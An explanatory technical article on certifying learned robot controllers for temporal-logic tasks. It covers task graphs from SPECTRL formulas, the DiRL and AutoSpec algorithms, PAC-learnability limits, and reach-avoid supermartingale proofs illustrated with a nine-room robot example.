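# Composing learned controllers with probabilistic guarantees for temporal specifications

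## What a controller, a temporal specification and a guarantee are

A controller is a rule that selects a machine's next action from its sensor readings. Engineers now often train a neural network to act as the controller instead of writing the rule by hand. Many of the tasks are long, such as visiting one place and then one of two others without touching a wall. Engineers can split a long task into short ones, train a controller for each, and run the controllers in sequence. It is then an open question what anyone can prove about the probability that the sequence completes the whole task. Answers draw on control theory, which supplies models of moving machines, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs.

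Take a robot in a building of nine rooms, laid out three by three. It starts in the bottom-left room and must reach the top-right room without touching a wall. Its motors are imprecise, so the same command does not always move it the same distance.

### Systems, policies and learning

The usual model for such a machine is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses the finite form, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, an initial state, and a function P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A finite list of states is too coarse for a robot whose position is a pair of real numbers, so *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*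 (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses vectors of real numbers for states and actions and replaces P with a probability density.

Researchers who prove things about controllers tend to write the model as an equation, a discrete-time stochastic system. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use the form

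x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), ω(t)).

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, π is the policy, and ω(t) is a random disturbance drawn anew at each step from a fixed probability distribution. The function f describes the machine's physics. In their version of the nine rooms, the building is a 3-by-3 square. The robot starts in a small square at the centre of the first room (both coordinates between 0.4 and 0.6), the target is the matching square in the last room (both between 2.4 and 2.6), and no step is longer than 0.1.

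A trajectory, or run, is an infinite sequence of states, actions and disturbances that satisfies the equation. Because of the noise, many trajectories can start from the same state. The start state and the policy together determine the probability of each set of trajectories, and therefore the probability of success.

A policy maps what a controller observes to its next action. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a general one may use the whole history. A task such as "A, then B" can require history, because the correct turn in a corridor depends on whether the robot has already been to A, and its position does not show that. A sub-policy is a policy for a single subtask. When a controller runs sub-policies in sequence, much of its memory is in which sub-policy is running, since that shows how much of the task the robot has completed.

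Reinforcement learning finds policies by trial and error. Usually the states and actions are known but P is not, and the learner can run and reset a simulator. The designer assigns a numerical reward to each state, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Most algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after k steps by γ^k, for some γ below 1.

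### Temporal specifications

A temporal specification formally states what must happen over a whole run of a system, in what order, and what must never happen. The most common language for writing one is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs. Its formulas combine yes-or-no facts about individual states, such as "the robot is in the top-right room", using "and", "or", "not" and operators about time.

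*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) illustrates the operators with standard control tasks. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is an "always" task, because the pole must stay up at all times. Driving a car to a goal is an "eventually" task. "Until" requires one fact to stay true until a second becomes true, and the second must become true at some point. For example, a robot may have to keep a cup upright until it reaches the table. The operators can also be nested. Swinging up a pendulum is "eventually always up", because the pendulum must at some point become upright and stay so from then on. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes an office robot that must keep returning to each of two offices forever, stay out of the conference room whenever it is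 busy, and visit the break room at some point.

These operators differ in whether a finite run can confirm or refute them. A robot satisfies "eventually arrive" once it arrives, whatever it does next, but a robot that has not arrived after an hour may still do so. One collision refutes "always clear of the walls", but no finite run without a collision can confirm it. Yang and his co-authors call a formula finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds.

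In a reach-avoid task, the system must reach a target set without first entering an unsafe set. In LTL this is "not unsafe, until target". For the robot, the target is the small square in the last room and the walls are unsafe. Manganaris and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the system must eventually reach one region and always avoid another, which also rules out collisions after arrival. The looser version suits a chain of subtasks, because after arrival a different sub-policy runs with its own unsafe set. Longer tasks combine reach-avoid tasks in sequence, with choices between them, and a task graph shows the possible sequences with one subtask per edge.

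Noise usually makes certain success impossible, so a probabilistic specification (φ, p) pairs a formula φ with a required probability p. The system satisfies it at a start state x₀ if trajectories from x₀ satisfy φ with probability at least p. Žikelić and colleagues require this for every start state in a given set. Jothimurugan and colleagues instead draw the start state at random and maximise the overall probability of satisfying φ. This overall probability can be much higher than the probability from the worst start state. For example, if a controller always succeeds from 95% of the starting square and always fails from the remaining corner, its success probability is 0.95 over uniformly random starts and 0 in the worst case.

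### What training leaves open

Žikelić and colleagues note that even a long training run does not guarantee that a controller satisfies its specification, because the reward function often only approximates the specification and reinforcement learning in continuous state spaces may not converge to an optimal policy.

Discounting can make the policy that maximises reward differ from the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival and γ is 0.99. A short route close to the walls takes 40 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, while a long route takes 120 steps and never fails. The expected discounted reward is 0.9 × 0.99^40, about 0.60, for the short route and 0.99^120, about 0.30, for the long one. A learner that maximises reward will therefore take the short route, although the long one satisfies the formula more often. With γ at 0.999, the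 long route has the higher value (about 0.89 against 0.86), but the designer would have to know the lengths and risks of the routes to choose γ well. More generally, Alur and co-workers proved, in a result that Palasamudram and colleagues cite, that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards preserves optimality or even near-optimality.

For long tasks, designers often add rewards for intermediate steps or penalties for coming near a wall, and each addition can create a mismatch between the reward and the formula. For example, a large enough penalty makes standing still the best policy. Jothimurugan and colleagues point to reward hacking, in which the learner collects reward without achieving the goal.

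Convergence is a problem even with finitely many states and the exact formula as the objective. Yang and colleagues show why with two small worlds. In each, the system starts in a state where one action leads to the goal with probability p per attempt and another leads to a dead end with the same probability; otherwise the system stays where it is. The worlds differ only in which action is which. Repeating the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, but a learner that has never seen the system leave its starting state can only guess which action that is. The chance of seeing it leave within N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 10% for p = 1/10,000 and N = 1,000. For any N, this chance can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough p. Yang and colleagues use this idea to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy, with any stated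 confidence, after a finite number of interactions with an unknown environment unless the formula is finitary, which reach-avoid formulas in general are not.

Algorithms with such a guarantee do exist for reachability in finite MDPs if the learner is given the smallest non-zero transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues instead have the learner guess this number, halving the guess and tightening the error tolerance at each stage. With probability one, every policy from some finite stage onwards is optimal. But that stage depends on unknown properties of the MDP, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for the policy obtained by stopping at a given time.

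All these results concern the search for the best policy. A guarantee for a particular controller requires only a lower bound on the probability that the trained policy succeeds, whether or not that policy is good. Most methods for certifying learned controllers rely on this separation between training a policy and bounding its probability of success. If training went badly, the method finds a low bound or none at all, but any bound it does find still holds.

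### Three kinds of claim about success

The claim "the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.9" may be a theorem, an inference from samples or a report of test results, and each has different grounds and assumptions.

A proof against a known model derives the bound from f and the distribution of the noise. It often uses a certificate, a checkable function on states from which the bound follows. The method of Žikelić and colleagues takes f and the noise distribution as inputs. It also requires the state space to be closed and bounded and f to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the distance between two next states is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the present ones. The resulting bound covers every permitted starting state and trajectories without a time limit, but it applies to the robot only as far as the equation describes the robot. That is a serious restriction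 in practice. Manganaris and colleagues survey methods that compute the set of all states a learned controller can reach, and find that most successes so far come from small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, with accurate deterministic models.

A statistical guarantee does not require a formula for f. Someone fixes the policy, runs it n times and counts the successes, and a standard inequality such as Hoeffding's turns the count into a bound. If 950 of 1,000 independent runs succeed, the robot's true probability of success is at least 0.907 with 95% confidence. The 95% means that, among many experiments of this kind, at most one in twenty would give a false bound. The inference assumes that the simulator produces trajectories with the same probabilities as the real system, that the sampled starting states resemble those encountered in use, and that the runs were not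 also used to choose the policy.

Each run must also be judged a success or a failure. Žikelić and colleagues object that statistical methods often assume a finite horizon and usually can't be applied without one. This is right for "always" specifications, but a reach-avoid task can be given a deadline. Any run that succeeds within 500 steps also succeeds when there is no deadline, so a lower bound on the probability of success within 500 steps is also a lower bound on the probability of success without a deadline, though it may be a loose one.

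An observed success rate is the fraction of runs that succeeded, such as 950 out of 1,000. Researchers in reinforcement learning report this figure most often. Because it assumes nothing about a model, it supports no conclusions about other runs until someone adds sampling assumptions and computes a confidence bound. A related practice is to search for failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of the specification and say that failures are typically found through simulation. Such a search can expose a fault, but finding none does not prove that the system meets the specification. If the specification only requires success with a probability p below 1, a single failure does not disprove the claim that the system meets it. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also distinguishes sampling-based failure analysis from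 formal methods.

### Why train one sub-policy per room

The nine-room example comes from Jothimurugan and colleagues, whose robot had to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. They trained a separate policy for each subtask, only when it was needed. The number of training samples grew roughly in proportion to the size of the specification, while the performance of rival methods dropped quickly as tasks grew. Short subtasks give a learner useful feedback sooner, whereas a learner trained on the whole task at once gets little until it happens to complete a long sequence of moves.

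Short tasks are also easier to verify. Žikelić and colleagues added noise to the environment and first trained a single policy for the whole crossing. It occasionally hit a wall, and their verification procedure ended without a bound. They then divided the crossing into subtasks between rooms, allowing four hours for each. This gave them several routes to try, and they found one from start to target made up of three verified sub-policies. Some other subtasks failed, including part of the simplest route, through the bottom-right room, so dividing a task does not make every part provable. A provable single policy may still exist, because they tried only one procedure in one environment.

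Sub-policies can also be reused. One that takes the robot from the bottom-left room to the room above it is useful for any task that includes this move, and its proof remains valid as long as the walls, the noise and the permitted starting positions stay the same. The starting positions need the most care. Jothimurugan and colleagues warn that a sub-policy trained from the wrong distribution of starting positions can perform badly, because the previous sub-policy may leave the robot somewhere the training never covered.

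## Turning a temporal specification into a graph of subtasks

In a task graph, the vertices are regions or stages and the edges are subtasks. A controller completes the task by following a path from the initial vertex to a final one, using one sub-policy per edge. Engineers derive the graph from the formula, from an automaton that tracks progress through the formula, or from the layout of the environment. This choice determines which sub-policies they must train and later certify.

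### The SPECTRL language

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, introduced SPECTRL, a restricted temporal logic for tasks with several stages. Its building blocks are predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a single state. For example, "reach x" holds when the robot is less than one unit from the point x, and "avoid O" holds when it is outside the region O. The user can supply any such test and combine tests with "and" and "or". A specification φ then takes one of four forms, where b is a predicate:

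- "achieve b": the run reaches a state in which b holds.
- "φ₁ ensuring b": the run satisfies φ₁, and b holds in every state along the way.
- "φ₁; φ₂": the run satisfies φ₁ and then φ₂. Formally, some time step splits the run into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second part that satisfies φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂": the run satisfies at least one of the two.

These definitions apply to finite runs. An infinite run satisfies φ if some finite initial part of it does.

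SPECTRL has no "and" between tasks, so to require visits to A and B in either order, the user has to write "A then B, or B then A". Visiting three regions in any order requires six sequences.

### From the formula to the graph

In 2021 Jothimurugan and colleagues showed how to translate every SPECTRL formula into an abstract graph. This graph is directed and acyclic, meaning each edge has a direction and no path returns to a vertex it has left. It has one initial vertex u₀ and a set F of final vertices. A map β assigns each vertex u a region β(u) of the state space, and these regions may overlap. Each edge has a safety condition, given as the set of finite runs that the system may follow along that edge.

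An infinite run s₀, s₁, s₂, … traverses the graph if there are a path u₀ → u₁ → … → u_k to a final vertex and time steps 0 = i₀ ≤ i₁ < … < i_k such that the state at each time i_j lies in β(u_j) and the part of the run between i_j and i_(j+1) is safe for the edge u_j → u_(j+1).

In SPECTRL, the task "reach A or B, then C, avoiding walls" is written ((achieve A or achieve B); achieve C) ensuring clear, where "clear" holds in every state that does not touch a wall. The translation into a graph starts with the innermost expressions and works outward.

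1. "Achieve A" becomes a graph with two vertices, u₀ and A, and one edge between them. Every run is safe for this edge. "Achieve B" and "achieve C" become similar graphs.
2. For "or", the translation merges the initial vertices of the graphs for A and B. The merged vertex u₀ has an edge to A and an edge to B, and both A and B are final.
3. For the sequence, it deletes the initial vertex of the graph for C and draws edges from A to C and from B to C. Only C is now final.
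4. For "ensuring clear", it removes from every edge's safe set the runs that touch a wall, and removes from A, B and C any states that touch one.

The resulting graph has four vertices and four edges, and each edge is a reach-avoid task. A graph has at most one more vertex than its formula has operators, so it stays manageable even when the formula is long.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove, by induction on the structure of the formula, that an infinite run satisfies the formula if and only if it traverses the graph. Under any policy, therefore, the probability of satisfying the formula equals the probability of traversing the graph. Any later gap between a proven bound and the true probability must come from a step other than this translation.

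An edge in the graph can involve two safety conditions, one after the other. In the task "achieve A ensuring slow; achieve C ensuring quiet", the formula does not require the first subtask to end the moment the robot enters A. On the edge from A to C, the robot may therefore continue under the "slow" condition for a while before switching to "quiet". A sub-policy for this edge needs one bit of memory to track whether the switch has happened. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses a simpler definition with a single set of safe states per edge, so every edge is an ordinary reach-avoid task.

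The formula determines the graph's edges, but not whether the system can follow them. In the nine-room building, the graph has an edge from the bottom-right room to the top-right room, even though walls block the direct way between them. We can find out that this edge is useless only by training or by analyzing the environment.

### Automata that track progress

An automaton is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as new input arrives. For "A or B, then C, avoiding walls", four states are enough: "start", "halfway", "done" and "failed". The input at each time step is the list of regions that contain the robot. The automaton moves from "start" to "halfway" when the robot enters A or B, and from "halfway" to "done" when it enters C. Hitting a wall before "done" moves the automaton to "failed".

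The product of the automaton and the system is a larger MDP whose states are pairs (s, q) of a system state s and an automaton state q. When the system moves from s to s′, the automaton's rules determine the new q, so the pair moves with the same probability P(s, a, s′). The original task is now to reach any pair whose automaton state is "done". In a finite MDP, a policy that observes the pair needs no other memory to be optimal.

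Used as a task graph, this automaton has a single "halfway" state for A and B, so one sub-policy must reach C from both regions, even if they are in opposite corners of the building. The SPECTRL graph has a separate vertex for each region, and therefore a separate sub-policy for reaching C from each. The automaton needs fewer sub-policies, but each may have to work from a more varied set of starting states.

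Researchers have mostly used automata to generate rewards. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and co-workers proposed in 2018, is a finite-state machine with a reward function for each state. A reward for entering C only after A depends on the robot's position and the machine's state together, not on the position alone. Ordinary learning algorithms can therefore work on the product of the two.

The user has to write a reward machine by hand, whereas the original SPECTRL tool compiles one from the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues call the result a task monitor, which also has registers that store real numbers. For the task "reach q, then p, avoiding O and without running out of fuel", the monitor has four states and four registers. Two registers record how close the robot was to q and to p when each was counted as reached. The other two record its smallest distance from O and its lowest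 fuel level so far. The final reward is the smallest of the four numbers, and a run that ends early receives partial credit for completed stages. The policy chooses when a stage counts as complete.

They tested the tool on a simulated robot moving in a plane with noise and limited fuel, on tasks with up to five targets in sequence and a horizon of 40 steps. It learned policies with a success rate of at least 97% on every task, although on the two longest tasks only four of five training runs came close to 100%. Two rival methods, which trained one network without memory, performed poorly on the tasks with three or more targets. In one of these tasks, the robot goes from (5, 0) to (5, 10) and then has to pass through (5, 0) again on its way to a third point. A network that receives only the current state can't distinguish the two visits to (5, 0).

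Real-time deadlines require more memory. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal logic with numerical inequalities and time intervals, such as "reach the door within ten seconds". In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) translate STL formulas into automata with a clock, and add the automaton's locations and clock values to the state. They prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The proof covers only policies that reach this maximum, and a finite number of test runs can't establish that a policy does so in a noisy environment.

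### Graphs from a map or a designer

We can also represent a building as a graph, with a vertex for each room and an edge for each direction through each door. A three-by-three grid has 12 pairs of neighbouring rooms, so its graph has at most 24 edges. The graph usually has cycles, since the robot can go back the way it came. Engineers often need both this map of where the robot can go and a formula for what it must do. For example, the formula's graph may have a single edge from the top-left room to the top-right room, which the map divides into two moves through the room between them.

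A designer can also list subsystems directly. Each subsystem has an entry set of states from which its sub-policy may start and an exit set of states in which the sub-policy counts as finished. An edge runs from one subsystem to another when the first's exit set lies inside the second's entry set. This makes the handover between sub-policies explicit, but someone has to check that the list matches the intended task. The equivalence theorem for SPECTRL graphs cannot help with this check because it covers only graphs built from a formula.

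Andreas and colleagues proposed a hand-made decomposition that specifies even less, the policy sketch, which is a sequence of subtask names. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that the names indicate only which subtasks are the same, so the designer has to supply a reward function separately. A sketch can speed up learning, but it does not define success for each subtask, so there is no success probability to bound.

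### Training along the graph with DiRL

An abstract graph shows which sub-policies could be useful but not which are worth training. Jothimurugan and colleagues built the DiRL algorithm to determine this during training. It combines reinforcement learning with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path in a weighted graph.

DiRL gives each edge a weight of −log P, where P is the probability that the edge's sub-policy reaches the next region safely. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of edge probabilities.

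1. It selects the unprocessed vertex with the cheapest known path from u₀.
2. If this vertex is final, it stops and returns the sub-policies along that path.
3. Otherwise, it runs the sub-policies along the path and collects the states in which the system arrives.
4. It trains one sub-policy for each outgoing edge, using the collected states as starting states, and estimates each success probability by sampling.

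Suppose that the edges from u₀ to A and from u₀ to B succeed with probabilities 0.90 and 0.99. B has the lower cost (0.01 against 0.11), so DiRL processes B first and trains the edge from B to C. A wall is in the way, so this edge succeeds with probability only 0.05, and the path to C through B has a cost of about 3.01. A is now the unprocessed vertex with the lowest cost, and the edge from A to C succeeds with probability 0.95. DiRL returns the path through A, which has a cost of about 0.16 and a success probability of 0.855. A greedy planner would have chosen B for its easier first step and reached C with probability only about 0.05.

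Training in this order solves the starting-position problem for the path DiRL returns, because each sub-policy on that path has trained on the states its predecessors produce. It also avoids training sub-policies for edges that leave vertices with a higher path cost than the final vertex. However, Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees the best path only when edge costs are fixed, and here an edge's cost depends on how the system reached its first vertex. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore describe the order as a heuristic.

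The training reward for an edge can include a term for closeness to the target and a penalty for unsafe states. These terms may mislead the learner, but the estimate of P counts only complete successes. If a badly designed reward produces a controller that often fails, the edge therefore has a high cost, and the planner can avoid it if another route exists.

#### Experiments

The first experiments used the nine rooms, with up to 30,000 training episodes of 20 steps for each edge. Most methods did reasonably well on single-stage tasks, such as reaching either of two corners. Only DiRL and R-AVI learned to reach one of these corners and then go on to the top-right room when there was no obstacle. R-AVI is a hierarchical method that Jothimurugan and colleagues supplied with DiRL's graph. With an obstacle on the way to the top-left room, the easier first step led to the dead end, and only DiRL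 succeeded.

The longer tasks took place in a sixteen-room building. In each "segment", the robot had to reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms through one of the other two corners. The longest task had four segments, which gives a graph of 16 edges. No rival method got beyond one segment, while DiRL learned good policies for all the tasks, including in a version of the building with some doors blocked. The training budget went up to 72,000 episodes per edge. DiRL outperformed R-AVI partly because R-AVI retrains every sub-policy several times as the starting states change, whereas DiRL trains each at most once.

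In the third environment, a simulated robot arm with 25 numbers in its state had to move its gripper near a block, hold the block, lift it and bring it to a goal. With at most 4,000 episodes of 40 steps per edge, DiRL learned this task and a version with a choice between two pairs of goals, on which the competing methods were ineffective. Any probability of satisfying the formula is a probability of passing the tests that define its predicates. The test for "holding", for example, checks that the gripper is close to the block and that its fingers are about as far apart as the block is wide, but not that the grip is firm.

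#### What DiRL proves

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the assembled controller traverses the graph with probability at least e^(−c), where c is the total cost of its path and e^(−c) is the product of the edge probabilities. This is a lower bound because a run that misses one planned stretch may still satisfy the formula in another way. But the theorem uses the true edge probabilities for the true distributions of starting states, and DiRL has only sampled estimates of them. DiRL therefore maximises an estimate of a lower bound and gives no formal guarantee for the controller it returns. CLAPS, which Žikelić and colleagues used to verify their nine-room crossing, works on the same graphs but trains a certificate for each edge.

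DiRL also requires a simulator that can restart from any state the system has visited. Without one, the learner can reach the region by running the earlier sub-policies again, which takes extra samples. DiRL uses the same path for all runs, which is another limitation. If the robot can enter A through either of two doors, the best continuation may depend on the door, but the returned controller always continues along the same edges.

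### What an acyclic graph leaves out

No path in an acyclic graph visits a vertex twice, so SPECTRL can't express the task of returning to each of two offices forever. The user can write out a fixed number of repetitions, such as three rounds of two offices as a sequence of six subtasks. But SPECTRL can't express repeating a subtask until some condition holds. Jothimurugan and colleagues list such loops and conditional subtasks as extensions for future work.

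The language also can't require permanent safety. An infinite run satisfies a formula as soon as a finite prefix does, so a robot that reaches C without a collision has succeeded even if it hits a wall one step later. This is harmless if the robot switches off on arrival, but a controller that must keep an aircraft flying needs a formula that covers the time after the last target.

Automata can represent unending tasks because they can contain cycles. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For the two offices, the automaton alternates between waiting for the first and waiting for the second, and one accepting state marks each completed round. Palasamudram and colleagues explain that reachability remains the core of the problem for such tasks. In a finite product MDP, one first finds all states from which some policy satisfies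 the formula with probability 1, and then maximises the probability of reaching them. The first step depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, so graph algorithms can solve it efficiently.

This division suggests how a task graph could cover unending tasks, with an acyclic part that leads to a good region and a cyclic part that the system repeats there. Ambadkar and colleagues propose the same split for extending their method. The cyclic part has no final target, so it needs a different form of certificate from the kind used for reaching a target.

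### Which formulas a learner can master from samples

Even if a graph expresses the task exactly, samples may not be enough to find a near-optimal policy. The standard criterion is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples can grow with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it can't depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

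Yang and colleagues' negative result rests on two worlds that a learner can't tell apart. They also prove the converse, that every finitary formula is PAC-learnable in finite MDPs, so the learnable formulas are exactly the finitary ones. A formula is finitary if it is both a "guarantee" formula, which a finite run can confirm, and a "safety" formula, which a finite run can refute. "Eventually arrive" is only a guarantee formula and "never collide" is only a safety formula, so neither is learnable in this sense. This holds even if the learner can sample any state and action at will, instead of following runs from the start.

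In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur and co-workers independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for reachability or safety. Yang and colleagues regard that theorem as a weaker version of their own, which covers every formula outside the finitary class. Alur and co-workers also showed that translation into discounted rewards fails for safety, as it does for reachability.

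These results apply to SPECTRL. "Achieve b" without a deadline is an "eventually" formula, so it is not finitary in general. Ambadkar and colleagues call SPECTRL a finitary fragment of LTL, but under Yang and colleagues' definition this is correct only with a deadline, such as the 40-step horizon in the original experiments. Splitting a task into subtasks doesn't remove this limitation, because each edge is still a reach-avoid task without a deadline. Limiting each training episode to 20 steps makes the subtask finitary, but the best policy for 20 steps may be riskier than the best policy with unlimited time.

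Researchers have found other ways round the limit, but each has a drawback. Some methods return a confidence interval on the success probability, but in the worst case it runs from 0 to 1 and so gives no information. Others assume that the learner knows some property of the environment, such as the smallest transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues also list the mixing time (roughly, how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour) and an expected distance. Engineers rarely know these numbers for a real machine.

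A common alternative is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces this approach to Sadigh and co-workers, who in 2014 turned LTL formulas into automata that generate rewards. Hahn and co-workers later found counterexamples to that translation, and they and Hasanbeig's group switched to a different type of automaton. The newer methods have extra parameters, and their optimal policies match those of the formula only as the parameters approach a limit that no training run reaches. For any fixed setting, the learner therefore optimises a proxy, and its reward does not reliably measure the probability of satisfying the formula.

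### Refining a graph that is too coarse

A formula can be correct and still give a learner too little guidance. Suppose the middle region of a two-stage task contains a trap that the robot can't escape. The first sub-policy succeeds whenever it reaches the region, even if it ends in the trap, and the second then fails however well it was trained. The AutoSpec method of Ambadkar and colleagues looks for such problems and changes the graph automatically.

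AutoSpec runs on top of an existing algorithm such as DiRL. When the estimated success probability of an edge's sub-policy falls below a threshold, AutoSpec samples runs along that edge and tries a series of changes, starting with the smallest. Four of these changes follow, with results from separate tests in small room environments.

| Refinement | Change to the graph | Success before | Success after |
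|---|---|---|---|
| ReachRefine | Shrinks the target region to the part that runs have reached | 15% | 85% |
| AvoidRefine | Removes areas where runs failed from the safe set | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint region from the midpoints of successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | Shrinks the source region to starting states that led to success | 40% | 80% |

A fifth change, OrRefine, adds a detour through another vertex that already has an edge to the target. In its test, the direct route was blocked, with a success rate of 0%, and the detour made the task possible.

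Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. This holds for ReachRefine and AvoidRefine because the new target and safe sets are subsets of the old ones. A detour is sound because all of it must stay within the blocked edge's safe set. So a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the refined specification is also a lower bound for the original. However, a refinement may exclude runs that satisfy the original, and a specification that no run satisfies would count as a valid refinement of any other.

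PastRefine needs particular care at the initial vertex. At other vertices, the preceding sub-policy can learn to enter the smaller region. But it may not be possible to choose where the robot starts the task, and a success rate measured from the favourable starting states does not apply to the others.

The largest tests used 100-room buildings and a task with two successive choices of route. In a fixed building, AutoSpec raised DiRL's estimated success probability from near 0% to about 60%. In buildings with random doors and regions, the probability rose from about 20% to about 60% according to the main text, though the appendix gives about 50%. AutoSpec trained four to seven additional edges, which increased the average running time from about 240 to 390 seconds. Each probability is the product of the estimates for the edges along the best path, using 1,000 runs per edge, rather than a success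 rate for complete runs of the task.

The threshold in these experiments was 0.99, yet several refined edges remained well below it. The published algorithm keeps a refinement only if it raises the edge above the threshold, so the experiments apparently used a looser rule.

AutoSpec also depends on the algorithm it is used with. With LSTS, which spreads its training effort over all edges instead of working outwards from the start, several edges in the fixed 100-room building never produced a successful run. AutoSpec then had no data to compute a new region from, so it made no refinement. More exploration may help, but no procedure can always find a sound refinement when one exists. Even whether a given policy reaches a region with a required probability is undecidable for general systems with continuous states.

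## Proving a success probability for one sub-policy

The general question is undecidable, but a certificate can settle particular cases because it only has to give a sufficient condition. A candidate certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state. If V satisfies a few inequalities, a lower bound on the success probability follows.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM), the usual certificate for reach-avoid tasks. A RASM is a function V that assigns a number to each state. For a robot that must avoid walls, V is low where the robot starts, high at the walls, and decreases on average with each step. The robot can hit a wall only if V rises despite this trend, and probability theory limits how often that happens.

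### The conditions on V

Take a sub-policy π with an entry set, a target and an unsafe set, and choose a number λ greater than 1. A continuous function V is a RASM if it satisfies four conditions for some ε > 0:

- Nonnegativity: V(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
- Entry: V(x) ≤ 1 at every state in the entry set.
- Safety: V(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state.
- Expected decrease: at every state x outside the target with V(x) < λ, the expected value of V after one step, E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))], is at most V(x) − ε.

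Each condition involves a single state and at most one step, so checking them doesn't require analysing whole runs. The decrease condition doesn't apply inside the target, because the sub-policy has finished there, or where V is at least λ, because the proof already counts runs that reach those states as failures.

Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions to prove that noise-free systems are stable. A Lyapunov function V falls at every step, so a run that starts below some level of V stays below it. With noise, V can rise on some steps and only has to fall on average, so the guarantee becomes a probability that the run stays below that level.

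For example, a robot starts at position 5 in a corridor that runs from the target at 0 to a wall at 10. Each step takes it one place towards the target with probability 0.8 or towards the wall with probability 0.2. Let V(x) = 2^(x−5). Then V is 1 at the start and 32 at the wall, so λ = 32. One step doubles V with probability 0.2 and halves it with probability 0.8, so its expected value falls to 0.4V + 0.4V = 0.8V. Outside the target, V is at least 1/16, its value at position 1, so the expected decrease is at least 0.2/16 = 0.0125 and V is a RASM.

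### Deriving the bound 1 − 1/λ

If a RASM exists, the sub-policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ from every state in the entry set. The proof uses a score M, tracked along a single run.

1. At time t, let M_t = V(x_t). If the run enters the target, set M to 0 and leave it there. If V reaches λ or more before that, set M to λ and leave it there.
2. While the run continues, the expected next score is at most M_t − ε. This follows from the decrease condition, since replacing V by 0 in the target, or by λ where V is larger, can only lower the score. Once the run has stopped, M stays constant. A process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value is a supermartingale.
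3. The expected score therefore never exceeds its starting value, which is at most 1. Let q be the probability that M has reached λ by time t. Since M is never negative, its expected value at time t is at least λq. Hence λq ≤ 1, and q ≤ 1/λ. This holds for every t, so the probability that M ever reaches λ is also at most 1/λ.
4. Every step that the run takes before stopping lowers the expected score by at least ε. The score starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε. A run therefore stops with probability 1.
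5. A run that stops without reaching λ has entered the target. It has also avoided every unsafe state, because V is at least λ on all of them. The probability of this is at least 1 − 1/λ.

The inequality in step 3 is a classical result about nonnegative supermartingales, often called Ville's inequality. Žikelić and colleagues use a convergence theorem for step 4, but counting steps gives the same conclusion and also bounds the expected duration.

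To prove success with a required probability p, we need λ = 1/(1 − p). λ is 10 for 90%, 100 for 99% and a million for 99.9999%. Proving success with probability 1 would need an infinite λ, so the method can't do it when there is an unsafe set.

In the corridor, the bound is 1 − 1/32, or about 0.969. The exact probability of success, from the standard formula for a random walk between two barriers, is 1 − 1/1025, or about 0.999. The gap comes from the choice of V. If the base of the power is 3.9 instead of 2, V still falls in expectation, λ rises to about 902 and the bound becomes 0.9989. With base 4, V no longer falls in expectation, so it isn't a RASM. The bound on duration is looser. For base 2 it is 1/0.0125 = 80 steps, but the true average is about 8.3.

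### Stochastic barrier functions

RASMs extend stochastic barrier functions, which certify safety alone. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced these functions in 2004 to bound the probability that a noisy system ever enters an unsafe set. The conditions are those of a RASM with no target and ε = 0. V is at most 1 on initial states, is at least λ on unsafe states, and doesn't rise in expectation. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof still hold, so the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

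A barrier function can't show that a robot reaches its goal. If the robot stands still, V is constant, which satisfies the condition for ε = 0. Requiring a strict decrease (ε > 0) rules this out, because V is nonnegative and can't keep decreasing by at least ε per step on average forever.

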